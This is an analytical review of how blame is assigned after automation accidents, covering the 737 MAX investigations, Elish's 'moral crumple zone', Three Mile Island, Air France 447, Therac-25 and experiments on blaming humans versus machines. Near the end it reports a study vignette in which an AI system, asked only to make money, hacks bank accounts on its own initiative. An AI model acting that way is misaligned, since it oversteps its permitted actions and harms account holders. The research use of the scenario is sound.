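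Neither the NTSB nor the BEA disputed MCAS's role, but both complained that the EAIB had neglected the crew's performance. The NTSB argued that correct use of trim and thrust would have kept the aircraft controllable. The BEA's *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines* sets out the case in detail, and much of it concerns the two minutes before MCAS first activated.

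When the stick shaker started just after take-off, the crew should have lowered the nose and disengaged the autopilot and the autothrottle, the system that sets engine power. They only lowered the nose. Five seconds later, a message on both displays warned that the two airspeeds disagreed. The checklist for that warning also begins with turning off the automatic systems. The pilots never mentioned the message, and the BEA thinks they probably never saw it. Instead, the captain tried three times to engage the autopilot, first at about 350 feet, although the airline's policy was to wait until 500 feet.

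The third attempt to engage the autopilot succeeded but made matters worse. Because of the faulty sensor, the autopilot used a minimum safe speed above 340 knots, the aircraft's maximum, and lowered the nose to accelerate. It disconnected after 33 seconds. Meanwhile, the autothrottle kept the engines at take-off thrust, and nobody reduced the thrust for the rest of the flight.

The captain partly corrected the first MCAS activation with only two seconds of electric trim, although he was pulling on the column with 100 to 125 pounds of force. After the crew cut off the trim motor with the nose still heavy, the speed rose past 360 knots. According to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023), the air pressure on the tail was by then so great that the pilots could not turn the manual trim wheel, which may be why they reconnected the motor.

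Ethiopia's EAIB concluded that opposing MCAS with either the column or the electric trim became harder and "eventually impossible", according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. The EAIB also criticised the bulletin Boeing issued after the Lion Air crash for not mentioning that MCAS acts only when the flaps are retracted. A crew who knew this might have left the flaps extended, which would have kept MCAS from starting.

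Part of the disagreement is about timing. The aircraft was probably beyond saving in its last half minute, as the Ethiopians maintained. John Lauber, a former member of the NTSB, also thought that excessive speed had made recovery impossible by the time the pilots tried to trim by hand. But in the minutes before that, the speed was lower and the electric trim still worked, so it is misleading to call the whole flight unrecoverable.

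It is harder to judge what another crew would have done. Some evidence counts against the captain, whose two-second trim input looks unusual compared with what other pilots did. The Lion Air accident crew, who had never heard of MCAS, fully countered most of its activations. Pilots who later flew the scenario in a Boeing engineering simulator also found it instinctive to trim until the force on the column went away, though they presumably had some idea of what was coming.

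The missed airspeed checklist looks far less unusual. The BEA faulted the Ethiopian crew for omitting it, but had earlier found no sign of the equivalent procedure in any of its thirteen Airbus events. The aircraft and procedures differ, and the Lion Air crew who flew the day before that airline's crash did use their airspeed checklist. Still, the omission is weak evidence that the Ethiopian pilots were worse than others. Their failure to reduce thrust falls somewhere in between. They should have reduced it, but the same broken sensor had stopped the autothrottle from changing mode, and the stick shaker was warning them that they were too slow.

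The first officer had about 300 total flying hours, and the BEA thought he was overwhelmed from the moment the stick shaker started. Another pilot with so little experience would probably have struggled too, so his performance was partly a result of how Ethiopian Airlines crewed its aircraft. The airline had also sent pilots the information about MCAS only through an electronic document system, which could not show whether they had read and understood it.

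An account that blames only the manufacturer can be as narrow as one that blames only the pilots. The BEA wanted an analysis of why the pilots acted as they did, including their training, their experience and the airline's organisation. The EAIB left out the crew's errors, and so also left out most of what those errors could reveal about the airline.

None of the agencies was a complete outsider. Ethiopian Airlines belongs to the state whose investigators cleared it, and the NTSB represents the country where Boeing built the aircraft. The BEA's agreement with the NTSB carries some extra weight because France, home of Boeing's main rival, had little motive to protect Boeing.

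Javier de Luis, an aerospace professor at MIT whose sister died in the crash, objected that the American and French comments treated secondary causes as equal to the primary one. He has a point, because lists of causes seldom show how much each one mattered. Boeing had put two crews, months apart, in a position where a single broken sensor could kill everyone on board unless they responded well. That does more to explain why there were two crashes than anything the Ethiopian captain did. The captain's actions help explain why his aircraft crashed when another with the same kind of fault had landed.

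### The limits of system-level methods

After asking why the captain trimmed so little, an analyst can ask about his training, the airline's training budget and the regulator that approved it. Nothing about the accident determines where these questions should stop. In *Human Error and the Problem of Causality in Analysis of Accidents* (1990), Rasmussen observed that analysts stop for practical reasons, when they run out of information, reach a familiar kind of cause or find something they know how to fix.

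The Ethiopian sensor is an example. The EAIB attributed its failure to a probable production defect, while the NTSB and the BEA concluded that a bird had struck it. Investigators would trace the first cause back to a factory and the second to the airport. According to AviationPros, the NTSB noted that an eagle had disabled an engine of a Boeing 767 leaving Addis Ababa about three months earlier, and that the Ethiopian investigators had not looked for bird remains beneath the point where the sensor failed. The evidence favours a bird strike, but it does not settle how far investigators should look into the airport's wildlife control.

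The lack of a stopping point also weakens any argument that a deeper cause makes a shallower one irrelevant. If the captain's training explains away his error, then the training manager's budget explains away the poor training, and so on up to the legislature, so managers would avoid responsibility as easily as pilots. It is more sensible to consider both causes and ask which of them someone can change.

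Boeing's mistakes also look obvious in hindsight, so it is fair to apply the substitution test to its engineers too. Their assumptions about pilots followed FAA guidance, and the NTSB was concerned that similar assumptions lay behind other airliners. Engineers elsewhere might well have made them too. It would be harder to argue that those engineers would also have failed to update the safety assessment after making MCAS much more powerful, as Boeing did.

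The choice of method also shapes the findings. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examined eight accident investigation manuals. Each manual rests on assumptions about how accidents happen, and investigators find causes that reflect those assumptions. An analyst using CAST has to look for a flawed process model in every controller and will usually find one, while an analyst who studies transactions will find missing messages. Neither method has an obvious way to record that a pilot understood the situation but flew badly.

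A reliable method should at least give similar results when different analysts apply it to the same accident. Much of the testing has involved the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which sorts causes into categories ranging from a pilot's unsafe acts to an organisation's policies. Its developers reported good agreement between coders. But Olsen and Shorrock (2010), in *Evaluation of the HFACS-ADF safety classification system*, tested the Australian Defence Force's version and found that coders agreed too little with each other, and with their own earlier answers, for the results to be dependable. Salmon and colleagues' analysts also agreed unevenly on Air France 447, though the problem was milder.

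Poor agreement among coders does the most damage to statistics that total coded causes across hundreds of accidents, such as the share due to pilot error or bad management. It matters less in a single investigation, where readers can check the analyst's reasoning against the recordings.

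## What a moral crumple zone is

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term for an operator who had only limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, so that the technology appears faultless. The name comes from the part of a car that folds up in a crash to protect the people inside, because the operator protects the technology from blame. This can happen before the cause of an accident is known, since investigations may take years and newspapers and politicians seldom wait for them before discussing who is to blame.

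Elish, a cultural anthropologist, came to the idea through the history of the autopilot. Elish and Hwang (2015), in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, found that responsibility had stayed with people as automation took over more of their work. She presented the term at a conference in April 2016. Her abstract, in the University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*, describes the operator as a component "intended to bear the brunt" of the penalties. Elish (2016) put a preprint online two days later and revised it until March 2019. The published article drops the word "intended", so under its definition an operator can be a moral crumple zone even if nobody planned it.

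The definition contains four conditions, though she does not list them:

1. Several people and devices shared control over what happened.
2. The operator's share of that control was limited.
3. Blame concentrated on the operator.
4. The technology kept its reputation.

An analyst can check the first two by reconstructing the accident and the last two by looking at what people said and did afterwards. Quartz's *When your self-driving car crashes* recounts a case in which the driver's control was not limited. In 1969 police stopped Milton Packin for speeding on a New Jersey highway, and he blamed his cruise control. Packin had switched the device on and chosen the speed, and the judge held him responsible.

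### Three Mile Island

Three Mile Island is a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. In its second reactor, one circuit of water carried heat away from the core, and a separate flow of water used that heat to make steam. Early on 28 March 1979, workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that made the steam. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to let out excess pressure. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

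A light in the control room led the operators to think that the valve had closed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the light showed only that a signal to close had been sent. Emergency pumps started automatically and pushed more water into the circuit. But the operators had learned to keep the water in a tank called the pressurizer at a specified level, and the water was now above it. Fearing that the circuit would fill completely, they cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods and severely damaged. The full flow would have prevented this even with the valve stuck open.

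The operators made a serious error, but they had little chance of understanding the plant from the control room. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and the printer that recorded the alarms fell more than an hour behind. One operator had complained about the control room after an incident in April 1978, but the company had changed nothing.

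Other operators had made the same error before. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, whose reactor, like Three Mile Island's, was made by Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also interfered with the emergency water, apparently because the level in the pressurizer was rising. Their reactor was running at only 9 per cent power, and the incident had no serious consequences. A company engineer warned in an internal memo that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core. Neither Babcock & Wilcox nor the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, told the companies running such plants what operators should do instead. The error therefore reveals little, by the substitution test, about the people on shift at Three Mile Island.

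The headlines still focused on the operators. Elish quotes the Los Angeles Times of 11 April 1979, "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error", and an Associated Press story that mentioned poorly designed control rooms only at the end. Time's *Human error is to blame* covered a later report by the NRC's staff. The same article described a film in which the company that ran the plant blamed equipment and ambiguous instruments as well as operators. The company had a motive for spreading the blame, since it was responsible for training the operators.

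The Kemeny commission's wording can support either view. Early in its report, it judged the equipment good enough that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". Elish reads this as a contrast between faulty people and working technology. But the commission's first finding lists human, institutional and mechanical failures together. In a passage that Physics Today quoted, the commission called inappropriate operator action the major factor, then traced that action to poor training, unclear procedures, a failure to learn lessons and the design of the control room. It attributed these shortcomings to the utility, its suppliers and the NRC, and concluded that such an accident "was eventually inevitable".

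The technology probably did not keep its reputation. Elish herself notes that the accident profoundly shaped the American nuclear industry. Some people did still trust only part of it, the plant's automatic safety systems. In a 1999 television documentary, the journalist Mike Gray said the plant would have saved itself if the operators had not shut off the pumps. The commission's finding about the emergency flow supports him on the cause, but his remark leaves out the light that had misled the operators.

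### Air France 447 in the news

Elish argues that American news outlets put the pilots in their headlines when the BEA published its final report on Air France 447 in July 2012. Her example is a CNN story headlined "Final Air France crash report says pilots failed to react swiftly". Readers learned only in the second half that Airbus had known about the icing of the Pitot probes. She contrasts this with the 1986 publicity for an earlier Airbus, the A320, when an expert promised that its computers would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot".

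Other coverage from 5 July, the day the BEA published the report, supports her only in part. *Probe of Air France crash in Atlantic blames pilots, training* (Williams, 2012), in the Los Angeles Times, followed the pattern and did not mention earlier trouble with the sensors. But New Hampshire Public Radio's headline, *Air France 447 Crashed Due To Faulty Sensors, Pilot Error* (2012), named the sensors before pilot error. The Christian Science Monitor ran a wire story whose opening sentence named pilot error, defective sensors, inadequate training and insufficient oversight. In Germany, DW ran *Pilot error, sensors blamed* (2012). These few stories cannot show what was typical, but American readers could find the sensors mentioned in a headline or a first sentence.

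The pilots also had a powerful defender in Air France, which had quarrelled with Airbus over who was to blame. The airline said the crew had faced conflicting information and had kept trying to fly the aircraft until the last moments. An airline has a reason to defend its pilots that a manufacturer lacks, because blaming them invites questions about how it trained them. Both companies were already under investigation for manslaughter, and French courts were still ruling on the accident in 2026.

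### The argument from certification

Elish also argues that regulation, not only journalism, leads to pilots being blamed. Regulators certify an autopilot as a piece of equipment. By the standard she cites, it is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. The autopilot on Air France 447 disconnected as designed. The accident then developed from the interaction between the automation and the pilots, which she argues no certificate covers. If the equipment met its standard, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned. American regulations reinforce this by making the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the software does.

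Air France's response to the final report came close to this reasoning. According to New Hampshire Public Radio, the airline said the aircraft's systems had worked as designed and met certification criteria. But it also said the crew had been properly qualified, which left no part of the system at fault.

The argument is too strong. The FAA guide that Elish cites is for small aeroplanes and airships, not airliners. The Pitot probes were also certified, and they iced up, so the pilots were not the only part of the system that failed. Certification also takes some account of how pilots and equipment interact. Boeing had to predict how pilots would respond to a fault in MCAS, and the FAA accepted its rating of the hazard.

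A weaker version of the claim survives these objections. When a regulator approves a design on the assumption that pilots will respond correctly, and a crew responds badly, the crew appears to be at fault and the design appears sound. Someone then has to re-examine the approval to find out whether the assumption was reasonable. Several official bodies did this after the 737 MAX crashes and found that the assumption was not reasonable.

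### Why blame fell on the machine after Therac-25

According to Elish, not every automated system produces a moral crumple zone. Her example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the mid-1980s. In her account, a technician rapidly typed an incorrect series of commands. The machine released radiation but displayed an error indicating that it had not, so the technician repeated the dose. In June 1986 a New York Times headline attributed a death to "Computer Mistake", and many lawsuits targeted the manufacturer.

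She gives three reasons why the technicians escaped blame. First, the accidents came to light slowly, and by the time the press reported them, months of inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. Second, the technicians could not tell that anything was wrong, except from patients who felt pain, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Air France 447 knew they had a problem. Third, the Therac-25 failed to do what its designers intended, while in the other two accidents, she writes, the system "performed as designed".

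A single case that differs from the others in three ways cannot show which difference mattered. The claim about design is the least convincing, because equipment failed in all three cases, including the relief valve that stuck at Three Mile Island and the probes that froze on Air France 447. The difference in what the operators could see seems a more promising explanation. People who know that something is wrong and then do the wrong thing are easy to criticise afterwards, even if nobody gave them the information they needed.

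Blaming the machine can also protect people, because the phrase "computer mistake" hides the programmers and managers behind the mistake. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) discusses the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of the computer as scapegoat, in which a machine takes the blame that belongs to the people or institutions responsible for it. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) adds that harmed people may blame the system because they don't know which of many contributors to blame. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, attribute the Therac-25 accidents partly to overconfidence in the safety of the design and poor risk assessment by operators and regulators, which led people to discount the incidents.

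### From the crews to the company after the 737 MAX crashes

If Elish's three reasons are right, the Lion Air crash should have produced a moral crumple zone. The crash was sudden and made news around the world, the pilots knew something was wrong, and MCAS worked as specified.

Boeing's early statements fit this prediction. On 28 November 2018, after Indonesia's preliminary report, the Associated Press (2018) reported that Boeing had called the 737 MAX as safe as any other aeroplane and pointed to the flight crew's actions and the airline's maintenance. In the company's statement, reproduced in World Airline News' *Boeing statement on Lion Air flight 610 preliminary report* (2018), Boeing noted that the report did not state whether the pilots had performed the runaway stabiliser procedure or used the cutout switches, as it had for the previous flight. This was relevant, since the switches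 had helped to save the previous flight. But the comparison encouraged readers to ask what the dead pilots had failed to do rather than why the aircraft had needed them to do it.

After the Ethiopian crash, attention moved unevenly from the pilots to the company. In early April 2019, Ethiopia's transport minister said that the crew had repeatedly performed all the manufacturer's procedures, according to HeraldNet. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, acknowledged that MCAS had played a role in both crashes, and said in a Boeing (2019) statement that the company was sorry for the lives lost. But on 29 April he told reporters that the pilots had not "completely" followed Boeing's procedures and that the company had found no "technical slip or gap" in MCAS, according to UPI's *Boeing CEO*.

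Politicians and pilots then argued over what other crews would have done. Gates (2019), in *Was pilot error a factor in the Boeing 737 Max crashes?*, reported that Sam Graves, the senior Republican on the House transportation committee, told a hearing in May that pilots trained in the United States would have handled both emergencies. Chesley Sullenberger, the airline captain who landed a jet on the Hudson River in 2009, testified in June that other crews who did not know about MCAS were unlikely to have performed very differently (Eno Center for Transportation, *House Panel Lets Pilots, Airlines Discuss 737 MAX*).

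The Lion Air flight the day before the crash counts somewhat against both men, because pilots from the same airline landed safely, though with difficulty, without knowing about MCAS. In any case, Boeing sold the aircraft all over the world, and the head of the NTSB said at a hearing that an aircraft has to be safe for pilots from different regions with varying training, according to FlightGlobal's *NTSB chair addresses aircraft safety at 737 Max hearing*.

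By October 2019 Boeing was the main target of blame. Muilenburg conceded to senators that "we have made mistakes" (Fortune, 2019) but insisted that Boeing had never blamed the pilots. In *Letter to Dennis Muilenburg, CEO of the Boeing Company*, Senators Udall and Blumenthal (2019) wrote that this was inaccurate and that his staff had told several Senate offices that the pilots and their countries' aviation culture were a significant part of the problem. They added that the original flight crew manual, which ran to more than 1,600 pages, mentioned MCAS by name only once, in a glossary of abbreviations. Muilenburg lost his job in December (Johnsson and Clough, 2019, *Boeing CEO is Out as 737 MAX Crisis Deepens*).

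Several controllers shared control of the aircraft, and the pilots' part was limited because nobody had told the Lion Air crew about MCAS. But blame did not stay on the crews, and the reputations of both the aircraft and its maker suffered, so over the whole period the case does not meet the last two conditions.

The four and a half months between the crashes come closer to meeting them, because the aircraft kept flying and Boeing publicly defended it. Paul Njoroge, who lost his family in the Ethiopian crash, accused Boeing of using the "fallacy of foreign pilot error" to avoid a grounding, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *FAA Faces Scrutiny and No Concrete Timeline*. The timing fits his accusation but does not prove it. The FAA had its own reason to let the aircraft fly, since it expected new pilot instructions to control the risk until the software was ready.

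A moral crumple zone can be temporary, so an analyst who claims to have found one should say what period it covers. Elish expects the pattern to form right after an accident, when there is little official evidence. The second 737 MAX crash, which involved different pilots and the same software, probably did more than any argument to end the moral crumple zone that formed after the first.

### How the term differs from related ideas

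Writers easily confuse the moral crumple zone with several older ideas about what can go wrong with blame or responsibility. The table illustrates the differences using the swimming pool accident, in which an attendant silenced an alarm while a controller added too much chlorine. The details of the accident change from row to row.

| Idea | What it describes | At the swimming pool |
| --- | --- | --- |
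| Scapegoating | People shift blame onto someone, often to protect themselves. | The manager hides the postponed calibration and tells reporters that the attendant was lazy. |
| Liability sponge | The operator absorbs the legal consequences. | The swimmers sue the attendant, whose name is on the shift log. |
| Problem of many hands | So many people contributed that it is hard to tell who is responsible. | The sensor's maker, the manager and the attendant each played a small part. |
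| Responsibility gap | It seems that nobody is fairly responsible. | Everyone took reasonable care, and the sensor drifted in a way that nobody could have foreseen. |
| Moral crumple zone | The operator takes the blame, and the technology appears faultless. | The town blames the attendant, and other towns go on buying the controller. |

In Slate's *Why Do We Blame Humans When Automation Fails?* (2016), Elish wrote that her metaphor "isn't just about scapegoating". In scapegoating, somebody usually chooses a victim, who may have had nothing to do with the accident. A moral crumple zone depends on the operator's position in the system. It can arise even if nobody lies, such as when a manufacturer advertises its software as safe, the law makes the pilot responsible, and reporters describe the last person who acted.

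Elish used "liability sponge" and "moral crumple zone" as synonyms in 2016. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) separates the two ideas. It uses "liability sink" for the legal problem, which arises because the nearest operator is often the easiest person to sue, and keeps "moral crumple zone" for moral responsibility. Elish's 2019 definition covers both moral and legal responsibility, although she says the article is about perceptions of blame and not legal liability. The distinction is useful because every newspaper may blame a pilot whose employer pays all the damages.

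The problem of many hands is one of four barriers to accountability that Nissenbaum identified in computing. The others are the acceptance of bugs as normal, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies that own software without accepting liability for it. Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone describes who absorbs the responsibility when these barriers exist, though she does not try to explain why they exist.

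A responsibility gap is in one way the opposite of a moral crumple zone, because too little responsibility falls on anyone rather than too much on one person. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on robot swarms in disaster response, gives an example of each. In its example of a responsibility gap, the system misses a casualty and no designer, operator or commander can answer for it. In its example of a moral crumple zone, people blame an operator for approving a triage category that the operator could not check. The two may occur together if people who cannot find anyone responsible blame the operator. But a moral crumple zone does not require a gap. Boeing's engineers and managers had made identifiable decisions about MCAS, and people could hold them to account while others were still criticising the pilots.

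### Limited control and deserved blame

Elish's definition refers to responsibility "misattributed" to the operator. We can't tell whether blame was misattributed without knowing where it belonged, and she gives no standard for deciding this.

She writes elsewhere of accidents "not entirely in their control", but that is true of nearly every accident. Even a drunk driver does not control the weather or the bend in the road. She also complains that control in aviation has become distributed while "responsibility has not scaled accordingly", which suggests that each person's responsibility should match their share of control. But blame depends on whether someone could reasonably have been expected to use the control they had, however little. Suppose a factory employs a guard whose only task is to press a stop button if someone falls onto the conveyor belt. The guard controls almost nothing,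 yet may deserve most of the blame if someone dies while he is off smoking a cigarette.

*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on civilian harm by military teams of people and machines, allows for this by describing the operator in a moral crumple zone as "potentially blameworthy", though unable to have caused the harm without the technology. Elish likewise accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse. Her evidence shows that the coverage concentrated on the operators and neglected the designers, managers and regulators, but not that the operators deserved less blame than they got. The objection is even stronger for the Uber crash in Tempe, where the safety driver may have been watching a television programme.

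The term is still useful if its definition omits the word "misattributed". A researcher can use newspapers and hearings to find out whether people blamed the operator and overlooked others who had shared control. Deciding whether that blame was unfair is a separate step that requires a moral standard.

This narrower version is less original. *Bad, mad, and cooked* points out that researchers have explored the idea since the 1980s. Elish herself cites Jerome Lederer, a leader in accident investigation, who argued in 1974 that "pilot error" did not explain why accidents happened and wanted categories such as pilot error induced by the design of the aircraft. Her main addition is the claim that blaming the operator protects the technology. The cases support this part least, since nuclear power and the 737 MAX both lost much of the public's trust. Air France 447 fits better, because the A330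 stayed in service even though the probes got much of the blame.

### What famous cases can show about frequency

Elish chose Three Mile Island and Air France 447 because they illustrate the pattern, so they cannot show how common it is. If operators took most of the blame in only five of a hundred accidents involving automation, those five would still be enough to fill an article. To estimate the frequency, researchers would have to start with accidents selected without regard to blame, such as every accident that one agency investigated in ten years, and examine the coverage of each.

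The bias could also run the other way, with operators in obscure accidents faring worse than those in famous ones. Famous accidents attract commissions, lawsuits and press investigations, which may eventually shift attention to the manufacturer, as happened with the 737 MAX. After a minor accident in a warehouse, the manager's report may be the only written account.

Counting cases would also require a stricter definition. In Slate, Elish extends the term to drivers who ran into Google's self-driving test cars. Ten of the first twelve crashes Google disclosed were rear-end collisions, and the company attributed all twelve to human drivers. Elish reasonably suggests that the test cars may have behaved in ways other drivers did not expect. But the drivers who hit them were not operating the automated system and had full control of their own cars. If the term covers them, it might cover almost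 anyone blamed after an encounter with a machine.

It is even harder to establish how often companies create the pattern on purpose. According to Quartz, if a court can hold only one side responsible, a car's designers have an incentive to leave the driver just enough control to be at fault. Its example is Tesla's plan to make drivers press the turn signal to approve a manoeuvre that the car had chosen and would carry out itself. The incentive is plausible, but a company might also want the driver's approval because its software was not reliable enough. None of the accidents in Elish's article provides evidence that designers gave an operator a role to deflect blame.

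Experiments avoid selection problems because researchers can present every participant with the same accident and vary only who or what was in control. Their results so far conflict. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites one study in which people blamed the automated driver less when it and a human driver had both erred, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more.

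## Whom people blame in experiments

Most experiments on blame for automation accidents use vignettes, which are short stories about an invented accident. These experiments can show whether people judge a human and a machine differently for the same mistake, but not whether the operator deserved the blame.

### When the driver and the car both make a mistake

Later researchers often build on five studies reported in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad and Levine, 2020). Participants read about a car with a main driver and a backup driver, whose job was to watch and step in if the main driver made a mistake. Either driver could be a person or a machine. In one story, the main driver was heading for a pedestrian and the backup did nothing, so both made a mistake. In another, the main driver was on a safe course and the backup swerved into a pedestrian,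 so only the backup made a mistake. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

The first study had 786 American participants from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. When only one driver had erred, people blamed that driver, whether human or machine. A backup machine that wrongly swerved got an average blame score of 84, while the person who had been driving correctly got 19. When both had erred, people blamed the machine less than the person. The person got 73 and the machine 57 when the machine had been driving with a person as backup, and 78 and 53 when the roles were reversed. These averages come from the team's preprint, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018).

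The gap arose mainly because the machine got less blame when it shared the car with a person. A person's blame rating was about 74 when they shared the car with another person, and much the same when they shared it with a machine. A machine's rating was 68 when it was paired with another machine, about 11 to 15 points higher than when it was paired with a person. The result is therefore a better fit for Elish's claim that technology escapes blame than for her claim that the operator absorbs it.

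The size of the gap varied widely. On a 100-point scale, participants blamed the human about 17 points more than the machine in the first two studies, and 11 points more in a study of 375 people who read the story as a realistic newspaper article. The last study used the same kind of article with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, and the gap shrank to 2.6 points. Awad and Levine count this as a replication, and the difference is statistically significant. They also warn that juries may let carmakers off too lightly when both driver and car have erred, but so small a gap in their best sample gives that warning little support.

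### Drivers who had almost no time to take over

Bainbridge worried about operators who have to take over suddenly after monitoring for a long time. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested how the public judges drivers in that position. They recruited 250 licensed drivers through Prolific, an online research panel, and analysed answers from the 238 who passed attention checks.

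Each participant read one of five stories about Robyn, whose car had driven itself without trouble for a long time. The car then encountered an unfamiliar situation and signaled Robyn to take over immediately. Robyn failed to take over, and the car crashed. Robyn had been watching the road in one story and was distracted in the other four, either by choice, such as by looking for a podcast, or because Robyn's mind had wandered.

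Participants held Robyn far more responsible than anyone else. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that the manufacturer's rating was about 56 points below Robyn's on a scale from 0 to 100, and the car's about 65 points below. Participants understood that a distracted driver was less aware of the road and less able to take control. But those who thought Robyn less able to take control did not hold Robyn less responsible or shift blame to the manufacturer. Distraction raised Robyn's rating by about ten points, and whether Robyn had chosen to be distracted made no significant difference.

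Beckers and colleagues believe that a driver's responsibility should match their ability to control the car, so they suggest that this much blame may be unreasonable. Many participants instead wrote that Robyn had agreed to supervise the car and should have expected the automation to fail. This reasoning is fair for a driver who looks for a podcast, because that choice partly caused the driver's inability to control the car. It is less convincing for a driver whose mind wanders, because nobody decides to daydream. But participants gave similar reasons in both cases, so they may not have noticed the difference. About four in five had rarely or never driven a partly automated car, and the stories did not mention how badly people monitor automation.

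### Paired with an AI system at work

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found a similar tendency to hold the human responsible in office work. They ran four experiments about errors in processing bank loans, with 1,801 participants in total. Participants read that a two-member team had made an error, such as discriminating against applicants, but were not told which member was at fault. One member was always a person, and the other was either a human colleague or an AI system, depending on the version. Participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to divide responsibility between the two.

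The person's share was larger in every experiment when the partner was an AI system. In the first experiment, participants who imagined themselves in the team took 41 points with a human partner and 48 with an AI partner. In a later experiment, the figures were 45 and 56. Participants also judged an employee they had only read about. If the team had falsified clients' financial information, they gave that employee 51 points with a human partner and about 65 with an AI partner.

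The researchers treat an even split as the correct answer, because the story gave no reason to blame one member more than the other. But someone could reasonably assume that the person in such a team is supposed to check the software. In the first experiment, participants with an AI partner still gave it slightly more than half of the responsibility. Participants also could not use the slider to blame the bank's managers or the company that made the system.

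### When people blame the machine more

The result can reverse when the machine chooses the harmful action. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told 50 people about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated the AI system's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45.

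A follow-up experiment compared three versions with about 160 new participants. When the user had told the system to hack the accounts, the user's blame score was 87 and the system's was 47. When the user had asked only for money, the user's score was 50 and the system's was 74. These scores hardly changed when the system had also chosen the goal, so blame depended on who had chosen the hacking. Because the AI system carried out the hacking in all three versions, acting last cannot explain the reversal.

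Participants still judged humans and AI systems differently. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking, participants saw the human as more of a cause than an AI system that did the same hacking. When they added the system's developer to the story, participants saw the developer as an important cause and the user as less of one, but their view of the AI system did not change.

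Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, varied how much of the work the AI did. Their 300 participants, aged 18 to 35, read about a legal decision that went wrong because it gave too little weight to mitigating information. Participants assigned most of the responsibility to the human reviewer when the AI had only searched and organised documents. They assigned more to the AI when it had done most of the analysis and the reviewer had mainly checked for obvious procedural errors. But the stories changed the AI's role, the reviewer's authority and the reviewer's chance to intervene all at once, so the study cannot separate their effects. Its records are also incomplete, and Liu and Li could not reconstruct exactly how the survey software assigned people to the stories.

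The table compares average ratings from the three research teams. Awad and colleagues' figures combine blame with causal responsibility, and Liu and Li's combine several kinds of responsibility.

| Study | Situation | Human | Machine | Scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Awad and colleagues | Only the backup machine erred | 19 | 84 | 0–100 |
| Awad and colleagues | Machine driving, person as backup, both erred | 73 | 57 | 0–100 |
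| Carro and Lagnado | The user ordered the hacking | 87 | 47 | 0–100 |
| Carro and Lagnado | The AI system chose the hacking | 50 | 74 | 0–100 |
| Liu and Li | The AI only searched and organised documents | 5.6 | 2.0 | 1–7 |
| Liu and Li | The AI did most of the analysis | 3.9 | 4.8 | 1–7 |

People mostly blamed the party they thought had made the harmful choice. They blamed the human most when that person had given the order, or had a duty to supervise and some means of stepping in, however little time there was to use it. Beckers and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people shifted blame to the car or its manufacturer if the occupant had no steering wheel or switch to override the automation. Having the last chance to act mattered much less. When both drivers erred in Awad and Levine's studies, being the backup instead of the main driver lowered a driver's rating by at most seven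 points and raised it by at most two, after controlling for whether that driver was a person or a machine.

When a fully automated car hit a pedestrian in Awad and Levine's second study, participants gave its passenger a blame score of 33 out of 100, even though the passenger had no control. This score may have little to do with automation, because some people seem reluctant to give anyone a zero. When a human driver in an ordinary car made the same mistake, participants still gave the car or its maker 36.

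Other published results are mixed. Carro and Lagnado's review of earlier work includes two studies of automated vehicles in which people blamed humans less than the systems. In a health care study, people judged humans and systems about equally, and in an agricultural study, they blamed a robot less than a person for the same decision.

### How operators and professionals assign responsibility

Operators may judge themselves differently from how the public judges them. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each emergency, the screen showed six possible actions, and a simulated AI system left six, four, two or one of them available, depending on the participant's group. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

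Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, whose ratings did not differ significantly from each other. All the groups rated the developer's responsibility about the same, so participants who felt less responsible did not hold the developer more responsible. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by giving operators a nearly meaningless choice to make them feel responsible. The study collected only participants' own ratings, and observers might still have blamed a participant who had no real choice.

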